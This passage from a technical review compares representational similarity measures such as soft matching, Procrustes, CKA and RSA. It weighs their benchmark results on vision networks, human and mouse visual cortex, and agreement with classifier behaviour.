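| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 |
| Singular vector CCA | 1.02 |

Among the three measures that fit a mapping from one population's units to the other's, d′ falls as the mapping becomes more flexible, from soft matching to Procrustes to linear regression. But strictness can't be the whole explanation, because linear CKA ignores rotations and still scores higher than soft matching. (RSA is a less clear case, because Wu and colleagues use the correlation-based version, which a rotation can change.)

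The gap between soft matching and Procrustes also depends on the statistic. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the study, also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random pair from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families. It is 0.926 for RSA, 0.899 for soft matching, 0.898 for Procrustes and 0.814 for linear predictivity, so soft matching and Procrustes are effectively tied. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variances, a d′ of 3.59 would correspond to an area of 0.99. The much lower reported figure suggests that a single cut-off doesn't work well for all the families at once.

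Family size also matters here. The 14 convolutional networks trained with labels account for 91 of the 125 within-family pairs, and several of these networks are closely related, such as VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation. A family of four has only six pairs, so its variance is hard to estimate.

Soft matching did less well when Wu and colleagues clustered the networks without using the family labels. It did not clearly organise networks outside the standard convolutional or supervised types. The researchers also compared the networks at three depths and checked whether the same pairs came out as similar each time. Soft matching was among the most consistent measures on this test, and CKA was among the less consistent.

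### Sorting brain regions

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on ten visual regions in four NSD participants. The measures ranked in broadly the same order as they had for the networks, with RSA, CKA and soft matching separating the regions better than the more flexible mappings.

The researchers also checked whether similarity falls with distance along the ventral stream. They assigned levels 1 to 5 to V1, V2, V3, V4, and the higher ventral region, in that order. The hierarchy score is the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two regions' difference in level and the dissimilarity of their responses. RSA and CKA scored highest. Soft matching came next, ahead of Procrustes and linear predictivity.

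In the brain results too, stricter mappings separate systems better than looser ones, but measures that compare geometry without fitting a mapping do at least as well.

### Combining several measures

Since different measures pick up different properties, Wu and colleagues combined them using similarity network fusion, a method from genomics:

1. For each measure, build a network that links all the systems, with links that weaken steeply as dissimilarity grows.
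2. Make a sparse copy of each network that keeps only the links to each system's five nearest neighbours.
3. Replace each measure's network with the average of the other measures' networks, smoothed over its own sparse copy. Repeat this several times.
4. Average the resulting networks.

Fusing the measures strengthens links that several of them support and reduces weak links that only one supports. The fused measure reached a d′ of 12.42 for the vision models and 21.45 for the brain regions, about three and five times that of the best single measure. Averaging the measures did worse than fusing them.

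These figures exaggerate the benefit, because d′ depends on how the scores are scaled. Suppose the within-family scores are 0.7 and 0.9 and the between-family scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so d′ is 4. Passing them through a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−20(s − 0.6))), raises d′ to 15, even though it keeps the scores in the same order and adds no information about the systems. Fusion also stretches the scores nonlinearly, and a plain average does not, so the average is a weak baseline. Running the same smoothing on RSA alone would show how much of the gain comes from combining measures.

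The fused clusters are more informative than d′. Self-supervised networks, which train without labels, grouped together across architectures, so the training method sometimes mattered more than the architecture. ConvNeXt and Swin grouped with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. When Wu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet photographs, the supervised clusters stayed the same but the self-supervised ones changed.

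### Are families the right standard?

Separating model families counts in a measure's favor only if the families represent images differently. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in *Measuring the Measures* that their standard rests on human intuition, and that networks from different families may converge on similar representations. A measure that correctly detected this convergence would score lower by that standard.

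A measure could also score well by detecting a trivial difference, such as layer width. The penultimate layer has 4,096 units in AlexNet and VGG16, 2,048 in ResNet, 1,024 in Swin and 768 in a standard vision transformer. Checking whether two layers have the same width would therefore sort many networks correctly without using their responses.

In a related study, differences in network width did not explain soft matching's success. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compared 19 vision models, including untrained ones. Soft matching separated convolutional networks from transformers better than any other measure tested, with an average d′ of 1.61. Repeating the analysis with 768 randomly chosen units from every network produced a table of similarities between models that had a correlation of 0.997 with the original.

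*Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* proposes a different standard, that a measure should respond to changes that affect a network's behavior and ignore other changes. By this standard, a difference between two architectures counts only if it makes the networks behave differently.

### Agreement with behaviour

Bo and colleagues tested this on 20 image sets. Most were altered versions of ImageNet photographs, such as sketches and silhouettes, and the others showed textures, flowers and faces. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the penultimate layer, then compared the classifiers' decisions and mistakes using nine behavioural measures.

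The behavioural measures clearly separated trained from untrained networks (d′ of at least 1.68) but barely separated convolutional networks from transformers (d′ of at most 0.61). The architectural differences that soft matching detects best therefore had little effect on which mistakes the networks made.

Bo and colleagues then correlated each measure's table of similarities between models with the behavioural one.

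| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The three measures that they single out for agreeing with behaviour are Procrustes, CKA and RSA, which all compare overall geometry. Soft matching is not among them.

However, this test puts soft matching at a disadvantage. Differences in tuning that leave the geometry intact hardly affect a linear classifier, so detecting them can only reduce a measure's agreement with the classifier's results. Bo and colleagues note that a sparser readout, in which a decision depends on only a few units, could give different results. That would be a fairer test of a measure designed to compare individual units, and probably a more realistic one for the brain.

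The untrained networks are another problem. Procrustes separated them from trained networks with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.55 for linear predictivity. Behaviour also separates the two groups strongly, so this one contrast could produce much of the correlation. *Contravariance Theory* makes a similar objection and predicts the opposite order for networks that all perform well, with penalised regression following behaviour more closely than RSA or CKA, which also respond to duplicated and rescaled units. Nobody has tested this prediction, but repeating Bo and colleagues' analysis without the untrained networks would be a simple start.

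We should not expect any measure of representations to agree perfectly with behaviour, because two networks can produce the same outputs from different internal representations, as Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) confirms this in experiments. Nearly all pairs of networks with representational similarity close to 1 had similar accuracy, but so did many pairs with low similarity. A low matching score is therefore weak evidence that two networks behave differently.

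### Where permutation Procrustes ranks

The largest benchmark to include permutation Procrustes comes from Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*. It covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. (It doesn't include the soft matching distance. Its "soft correlation match" is an older method from Li and colleagues.)

ReSi has six tests. Two of them use networks that differ only in their random initialization, and check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three use groups of networks whose training differed in how many labels were scrambled, how reliably an artificial cue predicted the label, or how heavily the training data were altered. A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether layers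 of a network are less similar the farther apart they are.

These are the results for ResNet-18 on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The group tests use the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and the others use rank correlations.

| Test | Permutation Procrustes | Procrustes | Linear CKA | RSA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
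| Output difference | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Scrambled labels | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Artificial cues | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Altered training data | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Layer order | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

Permutation Procrustes ranks between 10th and 21st of the 24 measures on these six tests. Linear regression outperforms it on all six, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues' results would suggest.

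The same six tests on a graph network and on the language model BERT bring the total to 18 results. Ordinary Procrustes does better than the permutation version in 14 of them and worse in three. Preprocessing is unlikely to be the reason, because a Procrustes distance that keeps the overall scale of the responses also does better than the permutation version in 12 and worse in four. Permutation Procrustes still does well in some tests, such as detecting scrambled labels in the graph network, where it ties for second among all 24 measures with a score of 0.90, against 0.43 for ordinary Procrustes.

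A likely reason for the poor results is that ReSi's groups contain networks with the same architecture but different random initializations. The axes of these networks agree only partly, so a matching measure finds differences even within a group that can hide the effect of training. Layer order is an even harder test for unit matching because successive layers need not contain similar units. ResNet-18's layers also become wider with depth, so a one-to-one measure has to pad the narrower ones.

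No measure did well in every domain, though. CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best overall measure for vision. It only checks how much each image's ten nearest neighbours in one network overlap with its ten nearest in the other.

### Mappings fitted between animals

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* proposes using data to set how strict the comparison is. Its "inter-animal transform class" is the smallest set of mappings that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. The paper proposes comparing a model with a brain using the same mappings, in both directions. Mappings that are too strict make the same brain area look different in two animals, while mappings that are too flexible make different areas look alike.

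The study measures this balance with the silhouette score. If a is the average dissimilarity between a set of responses and others from the same area, and b is its average dissimilarity to responses from other areas, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The researchers first tested copies of an AlexNet-like network trained from different random starts, treating each layer as a brain area. They fitted and tested mappings on 10,000 images. Soft matching had a lower silhouette score than penalised regression because it found too little similarity between copies of the same layer. The regression that reverses and reapplies the nonlinearity, here in its exact form, is intermediate in strictness and had the best score. A seven-layer network used as the mapping predicted responses about as well but separated the layers less clearly.

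Soft matching also separated areas less well than penalised regression in the mouse recordings and the human NSD data. In the NSD data, regression had the highest silhouette score and followed the visual hierarchy more closely. Regressions restricted to a few predictors, which are stricter than ordinary penalised regression but looser than soft matching, also did worse.

Whether strict mappings told networks apart better than looser ones also depended on the direction of prediction. The researchers compared four networks with the mouse data, using five layers from each. Soft matching separated the networks more than regression did when the networks were used to predict the brain, but less when the brain was used to predict the networks. Averaged over both directions, the two methods separated the networks about equally.

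The human results conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who used the same dataset and found that soft matching separated regions better than linear regression. Overfitting may be one reason. Wu and colleagues describe their regression as ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large weights, and this may have lowered their linear predictivity scores in the brain.

The choice of statistic could matter too. Suppose soft matching gives an average similarity of 0.15 within areas and 0.05 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.02, while regression gives 0.50 and 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Soft matching then has the higher d′ (5 against 2.5), but regression has the higher silhouette score (about 0.29 against 0.11, if dissimilarity is one minus similarity). Both statistics are valid, but d′ measures only the gap between the averages relative to the spread, whereas the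 silhouette score also depends on how similar two examples of the same area are. Applying both statistics to the same regions, with the same penalised regression, would show how much of the conflict remains.
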